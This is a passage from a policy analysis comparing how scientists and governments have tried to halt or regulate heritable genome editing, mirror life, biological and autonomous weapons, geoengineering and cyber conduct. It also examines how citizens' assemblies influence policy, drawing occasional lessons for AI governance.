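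In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already reliably keep a father from passing on the virus, so the editing had little medical justification. A few American scientists had known about the project, and some had objected, but none of them had a clear duty to report it or an international authority to report it to. Chinese guidelines already forbade such pregnancies but set no clear penalties. In 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

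The organisers in Hong Kong condemned the experiment but wrote that it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), Lander, Baylis and colleagues, including Paul Berg, tried to supply what the 2015 statement lacked. They wanted governments to forbid all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could permit clinical use if it first gave public notice, joined an international discussion of the reasons and found broad agreement at home. Governments did not adopt the plan. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

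National law has done more. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Since the end of 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to keep the drug regulator from considering any application for a trial. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. Some of these rules are older than CRISPR. A European convention of 1997 forbade heritable changes in the countries that ratified it, so those governments had decided the question long before scientists had a practical method. There is still no worldwide treaty, and by 2025 American start-ups were openly raising money for research on editing embryos.

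Shortly before the first summit, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha objected to the whole approach in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015). They argued that scientists who took Asilomar as their model had framed the questions too narrowly. Experts defined the problem as a technical risk and decided how to manage it, and the public could only respond to what was left. At Asilomar, for example, the scientists had concentrated on organisms escaping from laboratories, which did little to prepare anyone for the later fights over genetically modified crops that companies released on purpose. Jasanoff and colleagues wanted a wider group to help choose the questions, including what kind of future people want, who would benefit from the technology and whom they would trust to govern it.

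The 2015 summit partly met this objection by making societal consensus a condition, but its organisers provided no way to reach it. A wider debate might have given the halt more legitimacy, but it's less clear that it would have stopped a scientist who was working in secret and expected to become famous.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would reverse both. No one has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that a mirror bacterium might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise much of what they attack by its shape, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses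 that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and it might spread through many ecosystems.

Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They judged that the ability to make them was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, some of which are useful as drugs.

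In 1974 the scientists asked for a halt until a meeting could assess the risks. Adamala and colleagues asked for one that continues until someone shows that the risks are acceptable, which may never happen. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes a note from a British government meeting in January 2025: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Researchers can answer some of the questions safely. Institut Pasteur suggests putting ordinary bacteria in an environment of mirror-image chemicals, which would create the same mismatch. But no such experiment can show what a mirror bacterium would do across the world's ecosystems, so this temporary halt may amount to a permanent ban. Adamala and colleagues would probably not mind, since they see little benefit in making mirror bacteria.

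Nearly a hundred experts who met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 also concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the 2024 recommendations that September. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that scientists and funders first negotiate a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

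Zhu (2025), who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University, argued in Nature that limits on basic research would be premature. Zhu's group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It had been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and was still years from success. A mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs but would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell. Zhu would accept a ban on creating dangerous organisms, and proposed deciding on further rules once scientists assemble a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so Zhu thinks there would still be time to regulate.

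That checkpoint soon proved hard to apply. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by co-hosts of a September 2026 meeting in Singapore, does not count it as alive. It is debatable whether a cell that stops after a few generations is "self-replicating" in Zhu's sense, and nobody has the job of deciding. A checkpoint for AI training runs would also need a definition that developers can apply at the time and someone with the authority to apply it.

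Others want a fixed line. In *Decision Points*, Evans (2025) called for one as clear and practicable as the divide between heritable and non-heritable gene editing, but did not say where it should be. That divide was so clear that scientists recognised He Jiankui's breach at once, but it did not stop him. For mirror life, there is no agreement on how far back from a living organism to draw the line, because the same techniques lead to drugs and to mirror cells. The Singapore hosts would increase scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a mirror organism, much as Asilomar matched containment to risk. More evidence may not end the dispute. Two former members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board recall in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that well-informed people often could not agree on earlier risky research because they weighed risks and benefits differently.

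Governments and international bodies have started to act. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". According to United Nations University, they want something like a dedicated global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium.

The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, which bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote, as an example of dangerous research. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately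 funded work, and agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed guidance. The policy also ends federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it gives China as an example. As a result, Washington can't use grants to influence laboratories there.

As of late 2026, scientists broadly agree that mirror life should not be created, but no binding global ban exists. The halt also hasn't been seriously tested. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

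### Why some halts are easier to keep

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed finding? | Yes, on how to rank the experiments | Yes, that it was not ready for use | Broadly on the danger, but not on where to draw the line |
| Change of position? | Yes, researchers paused their own work | Yes, China toughened its law after 2018 | Yes, some scientists gave up a long-term goal |
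| Rule? | American funding rules in 1976 | National laws, but no worldwide treaty | An American funding ban in 2026 |
| Kept? | Mostly, in open research | Broken in 2018 | So far, but barely tested |
| What ends the halt? | A conference, within a year | Evidence of safety, and a consensus nobody measures | Compelling evidence that the danger is not extraordinary |

The recombinant DNA halt was the least demanding. It covered two types of experiment for a few months, and most of the people it affected depended on the same funders. Heritable editing was harder to police because a small team with access to a fertility clinic could do it. A mirror bacterium would require large investments and several major advances, so for now few groups could attempt one, and funders can stop most of them. This is a good reason to act early, and it also counts against Zhu's checkpoint, because each advance toward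 the checkpoint also makes the work cheaper for someone who ignores the rules.

But a pause can fail even with few participants. Only three governments took part in the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61, and it ended when one of them decided to resume. How much each participant gives up by waiting matters more. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 lost a few months, and those who forgo mirror bacteria lose very little that they can't get in other ways. A halt to AI development would stop work that companies and governments expect to bring enormous gains. Even for mirror life, agreement is weakest over the ribosome, where waiting could deprive patients of new drugs.

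## Why did some expert talks run for years without producing a rule?

Biologists can pause their own experiments, but only governments can agree to give up a weapon or let inspectors in. Since 1992, governments have held expert talks on biological weapons, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and have tried to start them on solar geoengineering. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding rule. People who follow them usually blame either slow procedure or governments that never wanted a rule. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a government that doesn't want a rule can blame the procedure for the lack of one.

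### Biological weapons: a study, a draft and a refusal

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Checking is difficult because the tanks that grow a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a few vials are enough to start a stockpile. In September 1991 the members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". According to VEREX's *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts* (1993), the group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 possible measures, including declarations of activities and inspections of suspicious sites. It concluded that some of them would make the convention more effective. A summary carried by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1993) describes this as a consensus report, so rival governments had agreed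 on a finding within about 18 months.

They then allowed a second group to work on a rule. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, was to "draft proposals to strengthen the Convention" for possible use in a legally binding instrument. The negotiators began in 1995 and hoped to finish before a conference in late 2001. By the spring of 2001, their chair had circulated a complete draft, under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

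On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. In a speech to the negotiating group, the chief American negotiator argued that the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Washington said the text could not be fixed and also rejected the whole idea of a binding protocol. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

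The VEREX finding could not have prevented this, because the experts had studied which measures might help, while the American government was deciding whether they would help enough to justify opening its laboratories and drug companies to foreign visitors. In the nuclear test talks, seismologists had likewise been unable to settle the question of inspections.

The United States may not have been the only reason the protocol failed. Several developing countries wanted it to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, and some critics of the talks think that dispute would have deadlocked them anyway. The Acronym Institute reports that diplomats suspected some delegations of endorsing the draft for political advantage because they expected the Americans to block it. Governments that expect a veto can support a treaty without expecting to be bound by it, so a long list of supporters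 is weak evidence that they would all have signed.

### Annual meetings without negotiation

In late 2002 the members settled for annual meetings, starting in 2003, with a mandate to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on set topics such as laboratory security, disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists. The members left verification off the list, and the meetings could not negotiate a treaty.

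The meetings gave governments a place to compare their laws and safety practices, but they didn't revive the work on verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the convention's 2022 review conference, credited that conference with breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock". By that count, the deadlock began in 2001, and none of the annual meetings held before the 2022 conference ended it.

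Common understanding can also fade as diplomats change posts, which they do every few years. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the talks for a network of campaign groups, writes in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) that several organisations had worked before the 2022 conference to teach diplomats how scientific advice to treaties works. By February 2026, he thought, perhaps only a handful of the people in the room had been through that training, and the lack of experience showed in some of the speeches.

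The 2022 conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group got 15 days a year for four years. An American statement at the time, published by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, welcomed the group. That is some movement since 2001, although Washington agreed only to recommendations.

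Delegates had formally or provisionally accepted about 75 per cent of a draft decision by February 2026 and 93.5 per cent by the end of August. These figures probably overstate the progress, because negotiators tend to settle the easy paragraphs first. In February the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that the remaining text might be the most difficult and reflected political choices more than a need for clarification. Delegates still disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Guthrie blamed "just a few delegations" for the delay and found that nearly all the others could accept the package without being enthusiastic about it.

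The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In August, Bencini was still optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse if it fails. Success would bring two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to help poorer members, along with more talks about verification. The delegates were still negotiating what talks about verification might cover 33 years after VEREX finished its report on the subject.

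### Autonomous weapons: twelve years to a definition

An autonomous weapon can find and attack a target without a person choosing it. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus.

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons began with a mandate only to discuss questions. In 2013 the members asked their chair to hold an expert meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles, which mainly affirmed that the existing law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain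 responsible for using them.

At the 2021 review conference, the members agreed on little more than recognising those principles again. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia did not want to commit itself in advance and the United States preferred a non-binding text. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan among the countries that blocked progress. Switzerland complained that some states had abused the consensus rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) saw a deeper shared understanding of the risks and a majority of states ready to accept limits, but said that the group's mandate gave it no clear direction. The experts had evidently learned from each other, but this had not changed the position of the states that opposed a treaty.

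Much of the argument was about which weapons a rule should cover. In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that nobody can switch off once they start and that learn and expand their own abilities. No army would have had to give up anything if those were banned. A wider definition would cover weapons already in service, such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

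The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft the group was using in December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The Harpy therefore probably qualifies, since its operators decide in advance what kind of radar it looks for but not which particular radar it hits. A missile that homes in on a tank picked out by a soldier does not qualify.

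The 2023 mandate for this drafting required the group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", and to report in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called this a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas. That was a little harsh, because the group now had a text to argue over and a deadline for finishing it. During one week in March 2026, the number of states that wanted to open negotiations based on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation.

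### How the consensus rule worked

The delegates had agreed on their draft paragraphs only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This principle is common in diplomacy and lets governments trade one paragraph for another. It also lets a delegation go along with a paragraph for two years and reopen it on the last day. Governments that could happily do without a result can then demand concessions from those that most want one.

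This seems to be what happened on 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements that people review AI-identified targets before an attack and that the weapons be predictable and reliable. The group then adopted the remaining text by consensus. It still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

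The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the delegates' views of the result a week later. The Dutch chair called it monumental. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still thought the text was a solid basis for a treaty. The American delegate was especially pleased with the definition, which the group had been unable to agree on for years. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Mei Ching Liu (2025) had named the definition as one of two main disagreements and doubted that the group would reach consensus.

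This agreement did not bring the opponents closer to a treaty, which suggests that the lack of a definition was not the real obstacle. Russia told the same meeting that its position had not changed. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, and hoped the group would remain a forum for discussion. India also wanted more time to deliberate. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups to study matters such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. France listed some of the same gaps but was willing to start negotiating, so the open questions, though real, were not what prevented negotiations.

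In November the members met to decide what to do next, and seven countries asked for negotiations on a set of rules. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. After talks that ran past four in the morning, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether the accord should be binding. The members now have a mandate to write an instrument, which they lacked before, but they have not agreed on whether it will be binding.

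Russia did most of the visible obstructing. In 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers, so delegates had to meet informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). The 2025 meeting, cut from three days to one, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. In November 2026, Russia's procedural objections forced the organisers to cancel several formal sessions, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

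But other governments were content with the result. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, relaying the Guardian, reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, and that the United States had proposed taking five years. Under a consensus rule, when one state objects openly, others that share its view don't have to. The rule may also let states support a proposal while expecting another state to block it, as it did in 2001. The same report listed China among the states willing to back a new protocol, and nobody can tell how China would have acted if Russia had dropped its objection.

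### Solar geoengineering: refusing the question

In the weapons talks, governments at least agreed to study the problem. They have twice refused to study solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere. One country might be able to do this alone and change the weather in many others.

In 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members discuss environmental policy, to commission an assessment of solar geoengineering and methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. The UN Environment Programme would have delivered it in 2020. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected, arguing that the IPCC was the right body to look at the science. The United States also opposed the precautionary language that European governments wanted. Switzerland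 withdrew the proposal.

It tried again in 2024 with a smaller request, for a group of experts to examine solar geoengineering alone. This time much of the resistance came from many African governments, supported by several Latin American and Pacific ones. They wanted the text to point towards an agreement not to use the technology, and feared that a neutral study would make it look respectable. Other governments would not accept that wording. A late compromise to collect only existing information also failed.

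Governments on both sides thought that the study would itself be a kind of answer, which made it harder to agree to than a study is supposed to be. Some of those who objected in 2019 seem to have expected an assessment to lead to restrictions, while many of those who objected in 2024 expected it to lead to acceptance. Both fears were reasonable. Between the two attempts, UNEP's director convened a panel of independent scientists, who reported in 2023 that the technology was not ready for use. The refusals therefore did not prevent research on the subject, but no government had agreed in advance to take the panel's findings seriously.

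### Cyberspace: norms without a treaty

Talks on how states should behave in cyberspace got further. Russia had been asking the UN to take up the subject since 1998 and favoured a treaty, while the United States thought existing law was enough. A first group of 15 government experts began work in 2004 and broke up the next year without a report. Later groups did better, and in 2013 experts from 15 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that existing international law applies to what states do in cyberspace.

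In 2015 a group of 20 experts added 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. It should also help a country under attack that asks for help. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. That month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

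The next group failed in 2017. Its members had to say how international law applies in cyberspace, including the right of self-defence and the law of war. Cuba's expert publicly refused, saying this would legitimise military action there. The American expert accused the objectors of wanting to act without limits. These diplomats had agreed on a principle and then had to apply it, a harder task than that of Sunstein's judges, who can decide a case without agreeing on a theory.

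In 2018 the General Assembly voted to create two rival forums, one proposed by Russia and open to every member state, the other a new American-backed group of 25 experts. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021 that reaffirmed the norms. A successor to the open forum then set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident, and in July 2025 its members agreed to replace it with a permanent forum. There is still no treaty on state conduct and no agreed way to establish who was behind an attack, so a government can endorse a norm and then deny breaking it.

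### Was it the procedure or the interests?

| | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons | Solar geoengineering | Cyberspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study, then negotiate, then discuss, now recommend | Discuss, then draft elements, now elaborate an instrument | None agreed | Study and recommend |
| Deadline | 2001 for the protocol, end of 2026 for the present group | 2026, then 2028 | 2020 in the first proposal | A fixed term for each group |
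| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus by custom, though the rules allow a vote | Consensus within each group |
| Did a major power prefer no binding rule? | Yes, the United States in 2001 | Yes, Russia and the United States | Yes, and the United States opposed even the study in 2019 | Yes, the United States, while Russia wanted a treaty |
| Agreed finding? | Yes, in 1993 | Yes, on a definition | No | Yes, that existing law applies |
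| Change of position? | Some, on discussing verification again | Little among the opponents | None visible | Some, on whether existing law applies |
| Rule? | None since 1972 | None binding | None | 11 voluntary norms |
| Kept? | No new rule to keep | No new rule to keep | No rule to keep | Often broken |

All four columns show a weak mandate or a consensus habit somewhere, but that doesn't establish that either one prevented a rule, because members also choose the mandate by consensus. When Russia accepts only a forum for discussion, the mandate is weak because of Russian opposition, and a better-worded one was never available. To isolate the effect of procedure, we need cases where the procedure stayed the same and the result changed, or where the procedure changed and the result stayed the same.

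In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same consensus rule and before any army had used them widely. The American government had opposed the ban for years and dropped its objection only weeks before it passed. In the cyber talks, groups of the same kind with the same decision rule succeeded in 2015 and failed in 2017.

The negotiators of the biological weapons protocol had nearly everything that campaigners want for autonomous weapons: a mandate to draft a binding text, a target date, a technical study that everyone had accepted and a complete draft. The United States still rejected the protocol. The Environment Assembly's rules would have allowed a vote on geoengineering, but the sponsors withdrew their texts, presumably because a study that the major powers had voted against would have been of little use to them.

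Opposed interests therefore explain most of these failures, though procedure also slowed the talks. The autonomous weapons group met for only ten days a year, the biological weapons group lost experienced people to routine transfers, and disputes over observers took up whole sessions. More meeting days and steadier staffing might well have produced the 2026 definition some years earlier, but they seem unlikely to have produced a treaty, given what Russia said once it had the definition.

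The effect of the consensus rule itself is clearest when only a few governments object and the rest could do something useful without them. The biological weapons talks of 2026 may be such a case, if Guthrie is right about how many delegations are holding out. On autonomous weapons, the ICRC counts 163 states that supported a General Assembly committee's October 2026 call to negotiate an instrument. Campaigners have suggested since at least 2021 that willing states write their own treaty elsewhere and put pressure on the others, as a group of states did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. South Africa and South Korea argued in September 2026 against splitting the talks this way, because the major military powers take part in the CCW.

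Moving the talks would remove the veto but not the reason for it. The General Assembly got around India's objection to the nuclear test ban by voting, and thirty years later India still has not signed. A treaty without the holdouts can still be useful if it shames them into changing their conduct, or if it mostly benefits the states that join. The landmine treaty had some of both effects. A geoengineering treaty without the holdouts would be much less useful, since one country outside it could still dim the sun for everyone.

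## What do citizens' assemblies add, and do governments act on them?

Diplomats in the weapons talks objected to texts because their governments had something to lose. Members of a citizens' assembly speak only for themselves and have no veto or army to protect. The main argument for consulting them is that many questions about risk are about values, which experts have no special standing to settle. A biologist may be the best judge of how likely a mirror bacterium is to escape, but not of how much danger other people should accept in return for new drugs. John Dryzek, a political theorist who has proposed a global assembly on genome editing, argues in Wellcome Connecting Science's *Wellcome Genome Campus Society and Ethics Research* that such choices "should not be left to experts".

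AI raises the same kind of question. In an interview in autumn 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. If rival states are to settle values first, as Sarewitz recommends, they need a procedure, and a citizens' assembly is one of the few that anyone has tried across borders.

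### How an assembly works

Organisers usually invite a large number of people at random, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. In principle, everyone has a roughly equal chance of selection, as *Reimagining Democracy for AI* puts it. However, most people decline, and the second lottery cannot correct for how much the volunteers care about the subject.

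Members then read a briefing and question specialists. Ideally, a panel of experts and interest groups has checked the briefing for balance. Members spend most of their time in small groups with a facilitator, who makes sure that everyone speaks but is not supposed to steer the discussion. At the end they draft recommendations and vote on them. OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, guidance from a group of mostly rich democracies, adds two conditions, which mainly concern the authority that commissions the assembly. The task should be a clearly defined question, and the authority should publicly promise to respond and then report on what it did.

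A hundred people is a small sample, but how much that matters depends on the purpose. If 50 per cent of a population holds a view, a random sample of 100 will usually put the figure between 40 and 60 per cent, which is imprecise for an opinion poll. The chance that such a sample contains nobody from a group making up 5 per cent of the population is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. For a group making up 1 per cent, it is about 37 per cent. An assembly of this size will therefore probably include people from most sizeable minorities but miss many small ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls such bodies "lossy" representations of the public, a computing term for compression that discards some detail. An assembly's vote is therefore less informative than the reasons its members give for it after hearing the arguments.

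### Asking the world about climate

Language differences make citizens' assemblies hard to run across borders. The first big attempt, World Wide Views on Global Warming, avoided this problem by holding each discussion within one country. In September 2009, about 4,000 people attended 44 meetings in 38 countries. They all got the same briefing and voted on the same 12 questions, which the organisers had written in advance to make the answers comparable. According to SCNAT's *Results of the World Wide Views on Global Warming*, 91 per cent thought it urgent to reach a deal at that December's climate summit in Copenhagen, and 89 per cent wanted industrialised countries to cut their emissions by at least 25 to 40 per cent.

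The summit ended without a binding treaty. Chris Riedy of the University of Technology Sydney, who helped run the Australian meeting, still thought the experiment was worthwhile, but said its eventual influence on climate policy was small (UTS, 2020). Einsiedel, in *International public participation and climate change*, saw an unavoidable tension in the design, because questions that match the negotiators' agenda produce answers they can use but leave less room for exploring the values behind a policy.

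The organisers repeated the exercise in June 2015, six months before the Paris conference, with closer ties to the negotiations. The secretariat of the UN climate convention helped initiate it, and two French ministries supported it. Around 10,000 people in 76 countries took part, including China and Iran. IISD reports that they worked in groups of six to eight on five themes from the negotiations and then answered 30 questions, all in one day. An eight-hour day would leave about a quarter of an hour per question, including briefings. *Global citizens 'very concerned' about climate* (2015) gives early results, in which 71 per cent thought the UN talks had not done enough.

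*World Wide Views Initiative Evaluation Report* (Goldschmidt and Scheel, 2016) draws on surveys of participants at 18 sites before and after the 2015 event. People at every site became more confident in their own views, which was one of the clearest changes, although many also reported that the discussion had lacked scientific information. The evaluators worried, reasonably, that the event had made some people overconfident. Participants also became more likely to call their own country the world leader in fighting climate change, which the evaluators named "climate patriotism". Opinions on how much climate change mattered to people's lives moved in different directions in different countries. Some national groups had no participants from certain age bands. A fair number of participants thought the votes had left out essential parts of what they had discussed.

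Governments reached an agreement in Paris, but they had set the deadline for it in 2011. There is no good evidence that the citizens' votes changed any delegation's position.

### The Global Assembly of 2021

The first assembly to bring people from different continents into one discussion met online in 2021. Its organisers, a group of civil society bodies, asked 100 people how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". A computer picked 100 points on a map of the world, and a community organisation near each point recruited candidates, sometimes by stopping people in the street. The members spent 68 hours in discussion over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six.

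*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the assembly using surveys, transcripts, direct observation and 48 interviews. The organisers used English as the language of exchange, and each member relied on a local host or translator. Translation quality varied, which may have kept some members from fully expressing their views. Members were most engaged when they made songs or videos about their own lives.

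The experts had recorded their testimony beforehand, so members had little chance to question them. Many members came to treat the assembly as a course, with the facilitators as teachers and the other members as classmates. They learned a good deal about climate change but argued with each other less than the organisers had hoped. Most called for fairer and faster action. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth or whether climate change was real. Curato and colleagues suspect that the experts helped set these limits, and recommend finding a democratic way to choose the agenda of future assemblies.

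Curato, one of the evaluators, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation was not fully independent. The team also concentrated on interviewing disadvantaged members, so its account probably gives more weight to their difficulties than interviews with a random sample of members would have.

Alok Sharma, the British minister who chaired that year's climate summit in Glasgow, called the assembly "a fantastic initiative" (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). Members read out their declaration at the summit on 1 November. It asked countries and people everywhere to keep warming to 1.5°C (Bürgerrat, *Global Assembly demands climate action*, 2021), already the more ambitious of the Paris Agreement's two temperature goals. The organisers presented the assembly's views on the sidelines, where delegations did not have to respond to them.

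*Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier assessments, including one by two of the assembly's organisers, found limited impact. Part of the reason is that no central authority makes climate law for the world, so a global assembly has no obvious body to advise. The paper recommends that future assemblies build links with many institutions instead of aiming only at the climate negotiations. The European Union is a partial exception, since its citizens' panels report to a body that can propose laws. About 2,000 people have taken part in ten such panels, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a practitioner.

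### Genome editing and the shrinking assembly

The 2015 summit on genome editing called for "broad societal consensus" but left open how to establish it. *Genome Editing*, an Australian study, observes that later expert reports all called for public engagement but gave little guidance on how to do it or what it was for.

Dryzek and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2020 by proposing a global assembly of at least 100 people, none of them scientists, policymakers or activists in the field. It might start by asking whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing at all. The organisers wrote in The Conversation's *Why we need a global citizens' assembly on gene editing* that it "remains to be seen" whether governments or the World Health Organization would seriously consider the results. A later description on researchportal.be is of a smaller assembly, with at least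 24 people meeting for five days and a report for the UN Secretary-General. If members were chosen at random, the chance of having nobody from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the world's population would be 0.6 per cent with 100 people and about 29 per cent with 24.

National exercises have gone ahead, including a British jury that spent four days in September 2022 on whether the government should under any circumstances consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos "for serious genetic conditions". A majority said yes. All 22 members had first-hand experience of genetic conditions, according to Innovative Genomics Institute's *UK Citizens Jury Human Genome Editing*. They knew far more than most people about what the technology might prevent, but their views could not show what the British public would think. The law has not changed. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation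 Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) found that jurors and experts alike had only modest expectations of the jury's impact.

### Ireland, France and the question of uptake

Citizens' assemblies within a single country have a better record. In Ireland, only a referendum can change the constitution, and politicians had long avoided same-sex marriage and abortion, the two subjects most likely to divide their parties. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians backed same-sex marriage by 79 per cent, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in May 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens then considered abortion, and 64 per cent recommended allowing it without restricting the reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's work, some party leaders came to support changing the constitution, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban.

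Irish assemblies could persuade a government to hold a referendum, but voters sometimes rejected the proposals, a fact that people who cite Ireland tend to leave out. On the same day in 2015 that they approved same-sex marriage, voters rejected a proposal to let younger people run for president, which had also come from the convention. In March 2024, they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed the wording.

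France had no such final step. In 2019 President Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice, and promised to pass on their proposals "without a filter". They produced 149. Macron rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and what happened to the rest was disputed. The government counted about 100 as wholly or partly adopted, while in March 2021 Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted about 10 per cent as adopted intact.

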